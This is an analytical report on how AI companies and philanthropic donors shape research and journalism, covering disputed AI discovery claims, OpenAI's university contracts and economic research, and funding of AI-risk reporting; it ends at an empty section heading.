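Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, told CNN that Anthropic's CRISPR-like discovery was "essentially the same finding" as unpublished work by the Copenhagen team. CNN's *Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* (2026) reports that the team had shared that work with Claude. Mestre did not accuse Anthropic of deliberate copying, and thought it more likely that people had guided the search more than the company suggested.

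In the *New York Times* article *Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026), Anthropic said that it had not trained Claude on users' conversations and that its biology team could not read them. If both statements are true, the Copenhagen team's work could not have reached Anthropic by either route. They do not settle Mestre's other point, about how much people steered the agents.

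Both accounts could be true. Two groups that look for unusual enzymes in similar data may find the same one, and a scientist who chooses a promising place to search may honestly regard the search as the AI's work. Biologists can compare the two findings once both are public, and can test what the enzymes do in a laboratory. To judge how independently Claude worked, they would need the instructions that staff gave the agents and a full record of the search, both of which Anthropic holds.

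Each side benefits from its own version of events. Anthropic sells Claude, and a discovery by AI agents is better advertising than a discovery by biologists using good software. The Copenhagen researchers could lose recognition for work they had not yet published. Universities are also in an awkward position, because their researchers now discuss unpublished ideas with products made by companies that compete with them in research.

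### A cryptography result without a published method

On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI published the announcement that outsiders were least able to check, a *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography*. Each company had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. They informed the US government before publishing the statement. They did not name the affected algorithms and are withholding their methods.

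In their statement, the companies said they saw no immediate threat to the public and that the newer American standards, which are meant to resist quantum computers, were unaffected. Both brought forward their own switch to those standards to the first half of 2027.

Britain's cybersecurity agency, which the US government had briefed, confirmed that the discovery was new and valid and concerned algorithms now in use, according to The Record's *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (2026). The agency saw no immediate threat. On 2 December the US National Security Agency had told the operators of the most sensitive American networks to "immediately accelerate" their own move.

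This is strong evidence that the discovery is real. Neither government agency sells AI, and a false alarm would waste their money and damage their credibility. But the public has to trust the agencies, because a university cryptographer cannot repeat the work without the method. The companies have a good reason for secrecy, since a published attack would help criminals before banks and websites had time to change their systems. Security researchers often warn those affected before publishing a flaw.

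Secrecy also left traders guessing. Bloomingbit's *FT Says OpenAI, Anthropic AI Research Did Not Break RSA-2048* (2026) reports that Bitcoin's price fell sharply. It also cites a *Financial Times* report that the findings do not break RSA-2048, a standard widely used in online finance. Traders did not know what the weakness was or who had given this reassurance, and the independent experts who would normally explain such a result could not tell them which systems were at risk.

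### arXiv, STOC and hiring

Academic institutions changed several rules in the same period, but mostly for a different reason. On 1 October 2026 arXiv, the preprint server for physicists, mathematicians and computer scientists, limited each submitter to two papers a month. It explained in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (2026) that monthly submissions had roughly doubled in two years, to 40,363 in September, and that moderators were seeing more "thin papers of narrow scope". It called the limit a stopgap in response to AI.

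Submissions rose again in October, to 42,152 (Times Higher Education, *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap*, 2026). October is a day longer than September, so the daily rate rose by only about 1%. One month is too short to judge the author cap, and co-authors may get around it by taking turns to submit.

STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, adopted experimental rules for 2027. The programme committee explained in *STOC 2027: Explaining the New Policies* (2026) that AI had made it much easier to write papers on important problems without understanding them. Nobody may submit more than five papers. The conference publishes the submissions with their authors' names, and an author of each paper must explain the work in a video. Authors and reviewers may use AI. In November the public list held 1,665 submissions, about twice as many as the previous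 two editions attracted.

A group of theory faculty also wants universities to change how they hire, as the computer scientist Lance Fortnow describes in *How Will We Judge?* (2026). Hiring committees would consider any of a candidate's works from before July 2026 and at most three from then on, and would test how well the candidate understands them.

arXiv and STOC gave reasons that concern papers written with AI, not company announcements. The timing supports those reasons, because arXiv measured its growth from the autumn of 2024, a year before Weil's post. Bloom described the same problem on a smaller scale to Quanta Magazine, saying that people without much mathematical training now post papers of 100 to 200 pages that AI has written and checked, and that "no human has read it, and no human is going to read it."

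Publicity could still have added to the increase in submissions. Company successes with the Erdős problems may have encouraged amateurs to try them, although hobbyists and undergraduates using publicly available models had produced most of the new results before May 2026, which surprised Bloom. Some of the extra STOC papers may be legitimate follow-ups to company results. One of OpenAI's October discoveries, for example, refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, an assumption about the difficulty of certain logic problems that many theorists had relied on in their work. The number of submissions does not show how many are follow-ups of this kind and how many are thin papers.

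Other changes came from the models' abilities and would probably have happened without any announcements. Noga Alon of Princeton, who has solved a few dozen Erdős problems, has stopped working on them because "there is no point anymore". Tao has left the Erdős problem community to focus on other work. Alon also says that first-rate mathematicians are moving to AI companies for the pay and because "maybe this is where the action now is".

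Publicity has most clearly affected how academics deal with the companies. The Fields medallists wrote their declaration in response to competition among companies, and the Yang–Mills committee asked for a public discussion of release policies after a company brought it an unexpected result.

Money connects the two causes, because whoever can pay for more computing can produce more results. In May 2026 a Google DeepMind team reported that its best agent had solved 9 of 353 open Erdős problems at a cost of a few hundred dollars per problem. If that is the cost of each problem attempted, and $300 is typical, the team spent about $106,000 (353 × $300), or nearly $12,000 per solution. At that price, a well-funded laboratory could buy a long list of publications for its job candidates, and limiting candidates to three recent works would reduce the advantage.

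## OpenAI's work with universities and economists, 2025–2026

OpenAI forms ties with universities when it wants a proof checked, but it also has more routine ones. It sells them ChatGPT, gives them research money and brings in their economists part-time to study how AI affects jobs. Its largest university customer is California State University (CSU), a public system with about 470,000 students. Universities seldom publish the terms of such deals, but reporters and professors obtained some of CSU's documents, partly through public records requests.

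### A customer that helps with the publicity

On 4 February 2025, CSU and OpenAI announced that all CSU students and employees would get ChatGPT Edu, a version of the chatbot for universities. It allows more messages than the free version, and OpenAI promises not to train its models on what users type.

OpenAI (2025) called its deployment at California State University (CSU) the largest implementation of ChatGPT by any organisation in the world, and wrote that CSU would become "the first AI-powered university system in the United States". CSU used nearly the same phrase in its own release, reproduced in Sonoma State University's *CSU announces landmark public-private initiative*. "AI-powered" has no agreed meaning, so nobody could check whether CSU was first.

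OpenAI's announcement also quoted CSU's chancellor, Mildred García, on making students "AI-empowered", so a public university helped to promote its own supplier. CSU wanted publicity too. *This big university system is embracing AI* (2026), an NPR report published by Michigan Public, quotes a December 2024 planning document in which CSU described a partnership with OpenAI as "a huge branding opp". Ed Clark, CSU's chief information officer, told NPR that the document showed how thoughtfully CSU had chosen a supplier, and that OpenAI was the most cost-effective option.

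CSU signed the contract without competitive bids, as MD Anderson had done with most of its Watson agreements. A second internal document advised officials to explain the lack of bidding by calling the deal "essential for the success of the CSU's AI strategy".

The companies' wording then came back to CSU indirectly. Reed's *California State University to Become First AI-Powered University System in US*, a post on the news site of CSU's Northridge campus, summarised an article from the trade site TelecomTalk that had quoted OpenAI's announcement about CSU.

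OpenAI had thin evidence that ChatGPT Edu would help students. The company cited Harvard researchers who had found that an AI tutor doubled students' engagement, but that tutor had been customised for one physics course. CSU's professors could build similar tools with ChatGPT Edu, though a student who simply opens it gets a general-purpose chatbot. OpenAI also cited a finding from Microsoft, which sells AI tools, that people with AI skills were over 70% more likely to be hired.

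CSU's release also announced an advisory board to "identify and advocate for AI skills" that California's workforce needs. Its members include CSU, the governor's office, and technology companies such as OpenAI, Microsoft and Google. The companies know which skills they hire for, but they also sell the tools that students would use to learn those skills.

### Price and budget cuts

California State University (CSU) agreed to pay nearly $17 million for 18 months of ChatGPT while it faced a $2.3 billion budget gap, according to LAist's *Inside Cal State's big $17 million bet on ChatGPT for all*. A CSU spokesperson said the money came from one-time funds held by the chancellor's office, not from campus budgets. In May 2026, CSU renewed the contract for three years at $13 million a year. By then it faced $144 million in cuts, and the state had deferred a planned 5% funding increase (Local News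 Matters, 2026).

The contract is too small to explain the cuts, since the original $17 million was about 0.7% of the budget gap. But a three-year renewal is harder to describe as one-time spending, and $13 million a year would pay for a noticeable number of lecturers.

The price per person is low and has fallen. The table shows each payment divided by the number of people it covers. For comparison, an individual ChatGPT Plus subscription costs $240 a year.

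| Agreement | Payment | People covered | Per person per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| CSU, January–June 2025 | $1.9 million for six months | 40,000 | $95 |
| CSU, July 2025–June 2026 | $15 million | 500,000 | $30 |
| CSU, July 2026–June 2029 | $13 million a year | 533,000 | $24 |
| University of California, from December 2026 | $1.2 million a year | 565,000 | $2 |

The last row covers the University of California (UC), a separate public system. The price comes from Daily Bruin's *UC signs deal with OpenAI to expand AI access, lower costs* (2026), which cites the *Los Angeles Times*. The headcount comes from Faisal's *University of California Gives 300,000 Students Free ChatGPT and Codex* (2026), an article on a small technology news site. On these figures, CSU, which signed its renewal six months earlier, pays more than ten times as much per person as UC.

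The two deals may allow different amounts of use, which would explain part of the gap. UC Davis' *New ChatGPT Edu Agreement Offers Expanded Features, Lower Cost, New Terms* describes an agreement for one UC campus that cut the yearly price of a staff licence from $240 to $144 but added daily usage limits. The *New York Times* reported in June 2025 that OpenAI hoped students would remain customers after they graduate, which may be another reason it charges little.

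These deals suggest that universities now want AI suppliers to offer a low price for everyone instead of individual licences, a promise to keep university data out of training, and a chance to leave. Clark told LAist that CSU had kept its first contract to 18 months in case something better came along. UC signed for one year, but CSU has now committed to three.

### Use and objections

By September 2025, more than 140,000 people at CSU, roughly a quarter of those eligible, had activated their ChatGPT accounts, according to the student newspaper The Orion. *CSU system renews $39M OpenAI contract* (Torres, 2026) reports that the share was about 47% a year later. If that share holds, CSU pays about $52 a year for each activated account. Activation figures also don't measure use. In a CSU survey in autumn 2025, 84% of students said they used ChatGPT, but only about a quarter of those used CSU's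 version, and the vast majority used the free one.

More than 94,000 people answered the survey, about 18% of those invited. About 64% of students said that AI had positively affected their learning, but roughly 65% were sceptical that it was benefiting education overall. CSU's officials and critics can each quote the figure that suits them. Clark cited the first when he told NPR that the survey showed strong support for AI, but an accurate summary would include both. The Los Angeles Times (2026) called the results mixed. The survey didn't ask whether people approved of the contract.

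Faculty opponents objected first to the lack of consultation. Martha Lincoln and Martha Kenney of San Francisco State University write in *Cal State's War on Working-Class Education*, published by the American Association of University Professors, that faculty learned of the plan from an email. They say only two professors and one student had sat on the committee that discussed AI beforehand. CSU says its advisory committee, which includes students, faculty and staff, unanimously recommended the renewal.

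Lincoln and Kenney also call the price extortionate, but LAist found that CSU paid far less per student than the other universities whose contracts it reviewed. Their claim that general-purpose chatbots were not designed for teaching is stronger. Their campus was planning to lay off 50 to 75 tenured and tenure-track professors, and they did not know whether they would keep their own jobs. This gives them a personal stake in how CSU spends its money, just as the branding plan gave CSU's officials a stake in the deal's success.

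The faculty union complained to California's public employment board that CSU had refused to negotiate over the initiative. In January 2026 the board issued a formal complaint against CSU. Lincoln and Kenney describe this as upholding the union's case, but the matter still went to a hearing before a judge after the two sides failed to settle in March.

Other professors support the contract. Nik Janos and Zach Justus of Chico State argue that without it, some students would have to use the limited free version and everyone's data would be less secure. Clark says richer campuses had already begun to sign their own deals, which would have left students elsewhere without access. Janos and Justus assume that students would use the better version if they had it, but many have not used it so far.

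CSU's publicity did not win over its critics. Hyson (2026) reports in *SDSU students call on university system to cancel contract with OpenAI* that students at San Diego State were still protesting in October 2026. At UC, faculty leaders called the new agreement "unwise", according to LAist's *UC gives students free access to ChatGPT* (2026). Lincoln and Kenney note that much of the press coverage of CSU's plan has been unfavourable. Some of that coverage also had outside funding. NPR disclosed that the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism and the Omidyar Network, a philanthropic organisation, supported its report.

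### The NextGenAI consortium

A month after the announcement that CSU would pay OpenAI, the company committed $50 million to a consortium of 15 research institutions (*Introducing NextGenAI*, 2025). SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI launches NextGenAI consortium with 15 research institutions and $50M in funding* (2025) lists Caltech, Duke, Harvard, Howard, MIT, the University of Georgia and CSU among the founding members.

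The $50 million covers research grants, money for computing and API access to OpenAI's models. An even split would give each member about $3.3 million, but the three kinds of support differ in value. A university can spend a cash grant on anything the terms allow, but it can use model access only with OpenAI, and researchers who build their tools around one company's models may find it hard to switch. Michigan's terms are less restrictive. According to the University of Michigan's *U-M, OpenAI launch partnership to expand AI research*, the university can buy computing power from any provider and the grants will go to its faculty.

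Most of the projects named at the launch apply AI. The Decoder's *OpenAI and 15 top universities launch $50 million initiative for AI research* lists work on rare diseases at Harvard and Boston Children's Hospital, digital health and manufacturing at Ohio State, AI literacy at Texas A&M and rare texts at Oxford. These subjects are worthwhile, but none is mainly about the harm an AI product might do. Industry-linked research on social media had a similar gap. Michigan's description does mention the societal implications of AI.

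These sums are small compared with what universities pay OpenAI. CSU's two contracts will bring the company about $56 million by mid-2029, more than it promised to all 15 members of NextGenAI combined. Such a university is both a customer and a recipient of funding, so a survey of professors' funding would capture only part of the relationship. It would record an industry tie for a CSU professor with a NextGenAI grant but not for an administrator who had staked the system's reputation on ChatGPT.

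Smaller gifts are harder to find. LAist learned from redacted documents that OpenAI gave $50,000 to the Texas A&M Foundation in February 2025 for work on AI literacy, a month before the university joined NextGenAI. The foundation is legally separate from the university and manages private donations.

### The resignations from OpenAI's economics team

OpenAI also employs economists, and their work has caused a dispute about whether a company can study its own effect on jobs. In October 2024 Miles Brundage, who led OpenAI's policy research, left and said it had become hard to publish on all the topics that mattered to him. The company disbanded his team and reassigned its economic researchers, according to Fortune (2024). That year OpenAI hired its first chief economist, Aaron "Ronnie" Chatterji, a former Biden administration official. He is a professor at Duke, according to Stanford Data Science's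 *Aaron "Ronnie" Chatterji*.

In December 2025 *Wired* reported that at least two members of OpenAI's economics team had left because the company had become reluctant to publish unwelcome findings, such as evidence that AI would eliminate jobs. One was Tom Cunningham, who left in September. eWeek's *OpenAI Researcher Leaves, Accusing Company of Silencing Research* (2025) reports that his farewell message described a tension between doing serious research and acting as OpenAI's "de facto advocacy arm".

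Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, replied to staff that the company should not avoid hard subjects. But he wrote that because OpenAI puts AI into the world, "we are expected to take agency for the outcomes". He wanted the company to build solutions as well as publish research about problems. A spokesman, Rob Friedlander, told *Wired* that OpenAI had expanded its economic research since hiring Chatterji and that the work covered disruption as well as benefits.

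Some reports used stronger language than Cunningham did. Landymore's *OpenAI Researcher Quits, Saying Company Is Hiding the Truth* changed "advocacy arm" to "propaganda arm", and its headline presented Cunningham as accusing OpenAI of something close to lying. None of the reports by Landymore, eWeek and Gizmodo (*OpenAI Accused of Self-Censoring Research That Paints AI In a Bad Light*) names a paper that OpenAI held back. The evidence consists of Cunningham's message, anonymous sources and departures that could have had several causes.

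OpenAI's reporting structure makes the complaint plausible. Chatterji reported to Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs and a former political adviser to Bill Clinton, according to Gizmodo. A researcher whose manager answers to the head of public affairs may learn which findings are welcome without being told. The global affairs team has also used the economists' work in its newsletter. The team's *AI at Work, Spring 2026* (2026) combined the economists' research with a survey of 5,060 people and reported that workers in riskier jobs were no more worried about losing them than most other workers.

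### The April 2026 study of jobs

*The AI jobs transition framework* (Richmond, 2026), the research behind that newsletter, sorts more than 900 American occupations into four groups. Alex Martin Richmond, a labour economist at OpenAI, started from an earlier estimate of how much of each occupation's work language models could affect. Richmond put occupations with little such work in the group with less immediate change. For the others, Richmond estimated how much demand would grow if the service became cheaper, and whether the law, physical work or personal trust would still require a human.

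The demand estimate uses price elasticity, the percentage change in the quantity people buy divided by the percentage change in price. If AI cuts the labour needed for each unit of work by 10% and the price also falls by 10%, an elasticity of −1.5 means that customers buy 15% more and employment rises by 3.5% (0.90 × 1.15 = 1.035). With an elasticity of −0.5, customers buy only 5% more and employment falls by 5.5% (0.90 × 1.05 = 0.945). The elasticity estimate can therefore determine whether an occupation appears likely to grow or shrink.

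| Group | Share of jobs | Task time AI could affect | Task time seen in ChatGPT use | Change in unemployment rate, early 2024 to early 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High automation risk | 18% | 90.0% | 23.8% | +0.3 points |
| Will reorganise, possibly with fewer workers | 24% | 67.1% | 14.9% | +0.3 |
| May grow with AI | 12% | 72.4% | 22.7% | +0.3 |
| Less immediate change | 46% | 27.4% | 6.4% | +0.6 |

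Richmond used OpenAI's GPT-5.4 models to estimate the elasticities from descriptions of each occupation. The study calls these estimates "GPT-generated proxies" and the least directly observed part of the framework. It also says they largely agree with published research, but the estimates for teachers range from −0.3 to −0.45, compared with −0.72 in the Wisconsin study it cites.

Richmond presents the ChatGPT data as confirmation that the framework works, because people use the chatbot about three times as much for tasks in the riskiest jobs as in less affected ones. A simpler explanation is that usage mostly follows exposure, the amount of work AI could affect, which the study treats as too blunt a measure. In the table, ChatGPT use in the riskiest group is 3.7 times that in the safest group, and exposure is 3.3 times as high. The data also cover only consumer accounts, so they would miss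 a company that automates a department by connecting its own software to OpenAI's models.

The unemployment figures are reassuring, but they leave out graduates who cannot find a first job, because Richmond assigned unemployed people to the occupation they last held.

OpenAI gave the study first to Axios, which covered it in *New AI jobs risk paper posits less doom and gloom* (2026). An exclusive is an information subsidy that also gives the reporter a story nobody else has. Axios still reported the 24% of jobs where employment could shrink and quoted the study's warning that its categories are "not job loss forecasts". Kollmeyer, in *Even OpenAi's top economist thinks the AI job apocalypse is overstated*, reported that "just 18%" of jobs were at higher risk and that most of those were more likely to be reorganised or to expand. The second claim is wrong, because the jobs likely to be reorganised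 or to grow are in separate groups from the 18%. According to the study, employment may fall in both the 18% and the 24% groups, which together make up 42% of jobs.

In the introduction, Chatterji warns against both overstating immediate disruption and understating long-run effects. The study is therefore some evidence that OpenAI does not publish only good news, though it cannot show what the company chose not to publish. Academics have also helped present the work to the public. Professors from Wharton and UCLA joined Chatterji and Richmond on an OpenAI panel, according to OpenAI's *Understanding the Labor Market Through Real-World Usage Data*.

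### Anthropic's gloomier forecasts

Commercial interest does not lead all AI companies to play down job losses. Anthropic sells much the same kind of product as OpenAI, yet its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has repeatedly warned that AI could automate large parts of white-collar work. The two companies released reports on AI and jobs within days of each other in April 2026, and *Less panic, more data* (2026), from the financial software company Ramp, compared this to a Tom and Jerry cartoon.

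David Sacks, the White House's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of a "regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", meaning that it used its warnings to seek rules that would favour it over its rivals. Warnings may also impress buyers who want powerful tools. But a theory that counts both reassurance and alarm as salesmanship cannot be tested, and the criticism of Bengio's open letter had the same problem. Sacks's criticism is some evidence that the warnings hurt Anthropic, which is a reason to think that Amodei means them.

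The two positions also conflict less than they seem to. Richmond's demand estimates extend only two to three years ahead, and the study leaves open the possibility that AI might eventually make some work so cheap that demand could not keep up. Both the study and a forecast of heavy job losses over a longer period could therefore be right.

A company's commercial interests seem to predict the remedies it prefers better than the forecasts it makes. OpenAI told CSU that students need ChatGPT to succeed in an AI-driven economy, and it told the public that most jobs are not in immediate danger. Both statements may be true, and both help it sell subscriptions. In the April study, Chatterji listed more advanced and easier-to-use models among the ways OpenAI was helping people through the change.

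### Who controls the data

The best argument for working with OpenAI is that it has information nobody else holds. ChatGPT had more than 300 million weekly users by early 2025, and the company's records show what they did with it, whereas surveys depend on people remembering how they use AI. Outside economists could also fix some of the weaknesses in OpenAI's own research. Richmond did not know any user's occupation and had to infer it from the tasks. A researcher with access to employment records might be able to match those tasks to users' actual occupations.

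OpenAI opened the Economic Research Exchange in June 2026. In its launch post, it promised "credible, independent evidence" and listed labour, inequality and public finance among the fields it wanted (OpenAI, 2026). In its request for proposals, OpenAI (2026) offers each project $25,000, plus $7,500 a month for a research assistant, and data under a non-disclosure agreement. It will not share conversations under any circumstances, which protects users.

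The suggested questions include some that could embarrass OpenAI, such as which workers AI displaces and whether it concentrates market power. Researchers control their study design and analysis, but OpenAI chooses projects partly for their fit with its priorities and decides which data to release. Researchers must share interim findings and publish through "the agreed OpenAI review path".

OpenAI gives four reasons for the review: accuracy, privacy, legal compliance and "appropriate context". Any holder of sensitive data would check for privacy, but "context" is vaguer, and a company might ask for more of it only when a finding is unwelcome. The terms don't specify who decides if a researcher refuses a change, though they are preliminary and the signed contracts may be clearer. Even without a veto, an economist who hopes to use OpenAI's data again has a reason to avoid a dispute.

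OpenAI has published the names of those who accepted, so their ties are easy to check. The list covers 14 projects by 19 researchers, from universities including Chicago, Columbia, Yale and Berkeley. At the advertised rates, a year of work on all 14 would cost about $1.6 million (14 × $115,000), a trivial sum for OpenAI. Economists at these universities are probably attracted by the data. The same page names three part-time "economists in residence", Annie Liang of Northwestern, Avinash Collis of Carnegie Mellon and Prasanna Tambe of Wharton, and three doctoral students working as visiting researchers. Reporters who want an outside opinion on AI and jobs may now need to consult this list first.

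Some of OpenAI's data come without these conditions. OpenAI's *ChatGPT's expanding world of work* (2026) provides figures on 165 kinds of work activity in nearly 100 countries, which anyone can download and compare with other statistics. OpenAI still decides what to count, and the figures cover only consumer use, but a researcher who finds something unwelcome in a public file is freer to publish it. In November, OpenAI and Upwork, a marketplace for freelancers, published *Work at the Frontier*, which reports shifting demand for freelance services, and larger budgets and more hours on AI-related projects. Both companies benefit if clients believe that AI creates work for freelancers, so it would be useful for an independent team to check the findings against the same records.

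The Exchange's shortest projects last two to six months, and OpenAI announced the first group in August, so there has been little time for results. If researchers on one of these projects find serious job losses and their results are published without delay, that would be better evidence against Cunningham's complaint than Friedlander's statement is. A series of optimistic papers would be harder to interpret, because the economists might have found good news, or OpenAI might have selected projects that were likely to produce it.

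## Philanthropic money in the debate about AI risk

AI companies pay people to study and write about AI, and so does a small group of donors, most of whom made their money in technology. These donors fund research, journalism and campaigns about AI's dangers, above all the danger that advanced AI could escape human control and cause human extinction. Many of them sympathise with effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how money and careers can do the most good. A donor who pays a reporter's salary raises the same questions as a company that does, even if the donor is sincere.

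### The donors and the universities

The largest of these donors is Open Philanthropy, renamed Coefficient Giving in 2025, which manages the giving of the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. Its grants include about $5.6 million in 2016 to start the Center for Human-Compatible AI at the University of California, Berkeley, and $55 million in 2019 to start the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a policy research centre at Georgetown University. The Georgetown grant is larger than OpenAI's whole NextGenAI commitment and about seven times Facebook's gift to the Munich institute. Open Philanthropy has also paid people to run student groups on AI safety.

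The Future of Life Institute, a campaigning non-profit, published the open letter of March 2023 that Bengio signed. The entrepreneur Vitalik Buterin gave the institute its largest gift in 2021, in cryptocurrency worth about $665 million at the time. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, helped found the institute and makes grants through the Survival and Flourishing Fund.

As with company money, the effect of these grants is hard to study because funders may choose people who already agree with them. Stuart Russell was warning about uncontrolled AI before Open Philanthropy funded the centre he founded at Berkeley, so the grant did not give him his opinions, though it did pay for researchers to work on the problem.

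Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a critic of "AI panic", argues that many groups that warn about extinction look independent but form one network, because they depend on the same few effective altruist donors. The funding does overlap. Open Philanthropy has given money to the Future of Life Institute, according to the Washington Examiner's *Tech donors fund media fellowship shaping coverage of their pet issue*, and both have funded some of the same organisations. If five groups with one funder issue the same warning, a reporter should not treat it as five separate opinions. But a shared funder does not prove that the groups take instructions, and few other foundations funded this work when it began.

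### Fellows in the Senate

In 2023 Politico reported that the Horizon Institute for Public Service had funded fellows who worked on AI in the offices of Democratic senators. The story, recounted in *AI critics funded AI coverage at top newsrooms* (Tani, 2025), described Horizon as "effectively created" by Open Philanthropy. The Washington Examiner has also reported on Horizon fellows at think tanks and government offices, who sometimes work on policies that matter to effective altruists.

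One objection to these fellowships is that a senator's adviser on AI law may owe the job to a foundation with strong views on what the law should contain. Defenders can point out that congressional offices have few technical specialists, and that scientific societies have paid for fellows in Congress since the 1970s. Those societies have interests too, though seldom in one contested subject. Stronger evidence of influence would be a clause that a fellow put into a bill against the senator's original intentions, or a comparison of offices that had fellows with similar offices that did not.

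Open Philanthropy reacted to the coverage much as a company might. Tani reports that Politico's critical stories bothered the foundation, and that it hired more political communications staff around the time it changed its name. Its communications director, Naina Bajekal, told Tani it was "a common-sense view shared by leaders across the political spectrum" that AI could speed up science and economic growth but might also pose unprecedented risks. Bajekal was previously executive editor of *Time*, one of the magazines that have hosted reporters whose salaries the foundation helps pay.

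### The Tarbell fellowships

Those reporters come from the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, a non-profit launched in 2022. Its fellows train for three months and then spend nine months in a newsroom, according to the center's *Fellowship* page. Fellows currently earn $75,000 to $120,000, and senior fellows up to $135,000. Past hosts include NBC News, Bloomberg, *Time*, the *Guardian* and The Verge. The programme grew from seven fellows in 2024 to 16 in 2025. At current rates, 16 ordinary fellows would earn a total of $1.2 million to $1.9 million a year.

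Manifund's *Tarbell Center for AI Journalism*, an entry in a public database of AI safety grants, records about $26 million from 11 funders since 2022:

| Funder | Amount | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $23,100,930 | 89% |
| Jaan Tallinn | $2,110,000 | 8% |
| EA Infrastructure Fund | $593,334 | 2% |
| Future of Life Institute | $150,000 | 0.6% |
| Seven others | $39,193 | 0.2% |

The Examiner reviewed the 2025 fellows' articles and found that AI safety and regulation were among their most frequent subjects. Its list included stories about chatbots and self-harm, deepfakes, cheating, biased models, data security and the energy that data centres use. This is weak evidence of donor influence, because the newspaper did not compare the fellows with other AI reporters at the same outlets. It also acknowledged that negative headlines attract more readers, which would explain much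 of the tone without any donor influence. And although the donors' distinctive worry is extinction, most of the subjects listed are everyday harms.

The centre's recruitment material is a better reason for suspicion. *Tarbell Fellowship 2025*, a call for applicants posted on a forum for effective altruists, described ideal candidates as people who "are concerned about the potential risks of advanced artificial intelligence". It called journalism a neglected career for people who want to reduce those risks, and noted that journalists could "drive engagement with specific policy proposals". This sounds more like recruitment for a campaign than for a newsroom. The next year's call, *Applications for the 2026 Tarbell Fellowship are open*, described ideal candidates as people who "are thinking deeply about the implications of transformative artificial intelligence", but kept the line about policy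 proposals. The centre says on its website that it judges applicants on "journalistic excellence and understanding of AI, not ideological alignment", which fits the new wording better than the old.

Tarbell's director, Cillian Crosson, told Tani that fellows and their newsrooms have full autonomy and that "Tarbell never directs coverage, assignments, or angles." People familiar with the arrangements at Bloomberg, NBC News and The Verge's parent company confirmed that the outlets' own editors supervise the fellows. Tani adds that fellows have written stories favourable to AI and stories critical of both OpenAI and Anthropic. The centre refuses anonymous gifts above $10,000, according to its profile on the donation site Every.org, *Tarbell Center for AI Journalism*.

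These safeguards are real, and stronger than those in OpenAI's Economic Research Exchange, but choosing the reporters still gives Tarbell influence even when newsrooms control the articles. Tarbell picks and trains the candidates before a newsroom interviews them, and the newsroom gains a reporter who covers AI, not housing or courts. Like a press release, a free reporter makes one kind of story cheaper to produce. The Examiner points out that NBC News took on its fellow a month before it announced major layoffs.

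The donors can also be the fellows' sources. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, recommended a $10,000 grant to Tarbell after several of its reporters had interviewed him. He wrote in the Manifund database that they made fewer factual errors than the average journalist and asked more critical questions. His knowledge of the subject makes this useful testimony, but an interviewee is not a neutral judge of the interviewer. An article that quotes him should now mention the grant.

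### OpenAI's complaint to NBC

*OpenAI accused of using legal tactics to silence nonprofits* (NBC News, October 2025) reported that OpenAI had subpoenaed at least seven non-profits critical of the company. OpenAI was seeking material for its legal battle with Elon Musk, and the non-profits called the demands overly broad and intimidating.

A Tarbell fellow wrote the story. OpenAI privately complained to NBC that Tarbell's funders included the Future of Life Institute, one of the groups mentioned in the story, and NBC then added a disclosure. According to Tani, OpenAI objected to who had paid for the reporting, not to the reporting itself. The company declined to comment to him.

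OpenAI was right that readers should have been told that the institute helped fund Tarbell. The institute provided only a small part of Tarbell's budget, but it was also a subject of the story. Bak-Coleman and colleagues found the same kind of omission in research on social media. Crosson replied that OpenAI was trying to discredit independent reporting instead of addressing its findings. He had a point too, because the subpoenas were real and anyone could check them, regardless of who paid the reporter.

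Tani, who covers the media for Semafor, thinks editors should hesitate before taking on reporters paid by an outside group with a point of view on such a big story. Semafor had a Tarbell fellow but ended the arrangement after a few weeks without publishing any of the fellow's work. Tani asked an expert on ethics in non-profit media for an opinion, but the expert declined because of ties to one of the organisations involved.

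### The size of the sums

Defenders of philanthropic money often point out, correctly, that it is small beside the industry's across the field as a whole, since the largest technology companies have committed trillions of dollars to future spending. In journalism, the two amounts are much closer.

| Commitment | Date | Cash | Product credits |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI to the American Journalism Project | July 2026 | $5 million | $3 million |
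| OpenAI to the Lenfest Institute | September 2026 | $5 million | $5 million |
| Tarbell to newsrooms and reporting projects | October 2026 | $10 million | None |

The OpenAI figures come from Axios' *OpenAI renews $5M bet on local news* (2026) and Abu-Fadel's *OpenAI adds another $10 million to Lenfest AI fellowships* (2026). OpenAI and Microsoft had already promised $10 million in 2024 to the Lenfest Institute, which supports local news (Axios, *OpenAI, Microsoft fund $10M Lenfest Institute AI local news project*, 2024). Semafor's *AI nonprofit will spend $10 million on journalism* (2026) describes Tarbell as close to the AI safety movement and gives the end of 2027 as the deadline for its pledge. In cash, the donors' side now matches what OpenAI promised these two organisations in 2026.

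OpenAI and Tarbell fund different things. OpenAI's grants help local newsrooms hire engineers and build AI tools. Tom Rubin, an OpenAI executive, told Axios that the partnerships served the company's mission and were not commercial. The grants do not pay anyone to cover OpenAI, but they make newsrooms familiar with its products and grateful for its help. Tarbell pays for coverage of AI itself. According to *Tarbell Center pledges $10 million for AI journalism by end of 2027* (Abu-Fadel, 2026), its first awards gave NPR $480,000 for *Machine Gods*, a video podcast by the technology journalists Kevin Roose and Casey Newton, and a separate $250,000. Tarbell's side is the smaller one in the wider contest, but it has more direct influence on which AI stories get written.

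Other funders have agendas too. The Pulitzer Center, which gives reporters up to $25,000 each to investigate AI, accuses Big Tech of "capturing media through grantmaking and pushing inevitability and extinction narratives" in *As Big Tech's Warnings Make Headlines, Meet the New AI Accountability Fellows*. It requires each fellow to carry out an "impact plan" for taking the findings to communities and policymakers who could use them. Tarbell has no requirement this explicit. The Pulitzer Center also attributes the extinction warnings to the companies, while OpenAI's allies attribute them to donors who want to restrain the companies.

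### The UN panel

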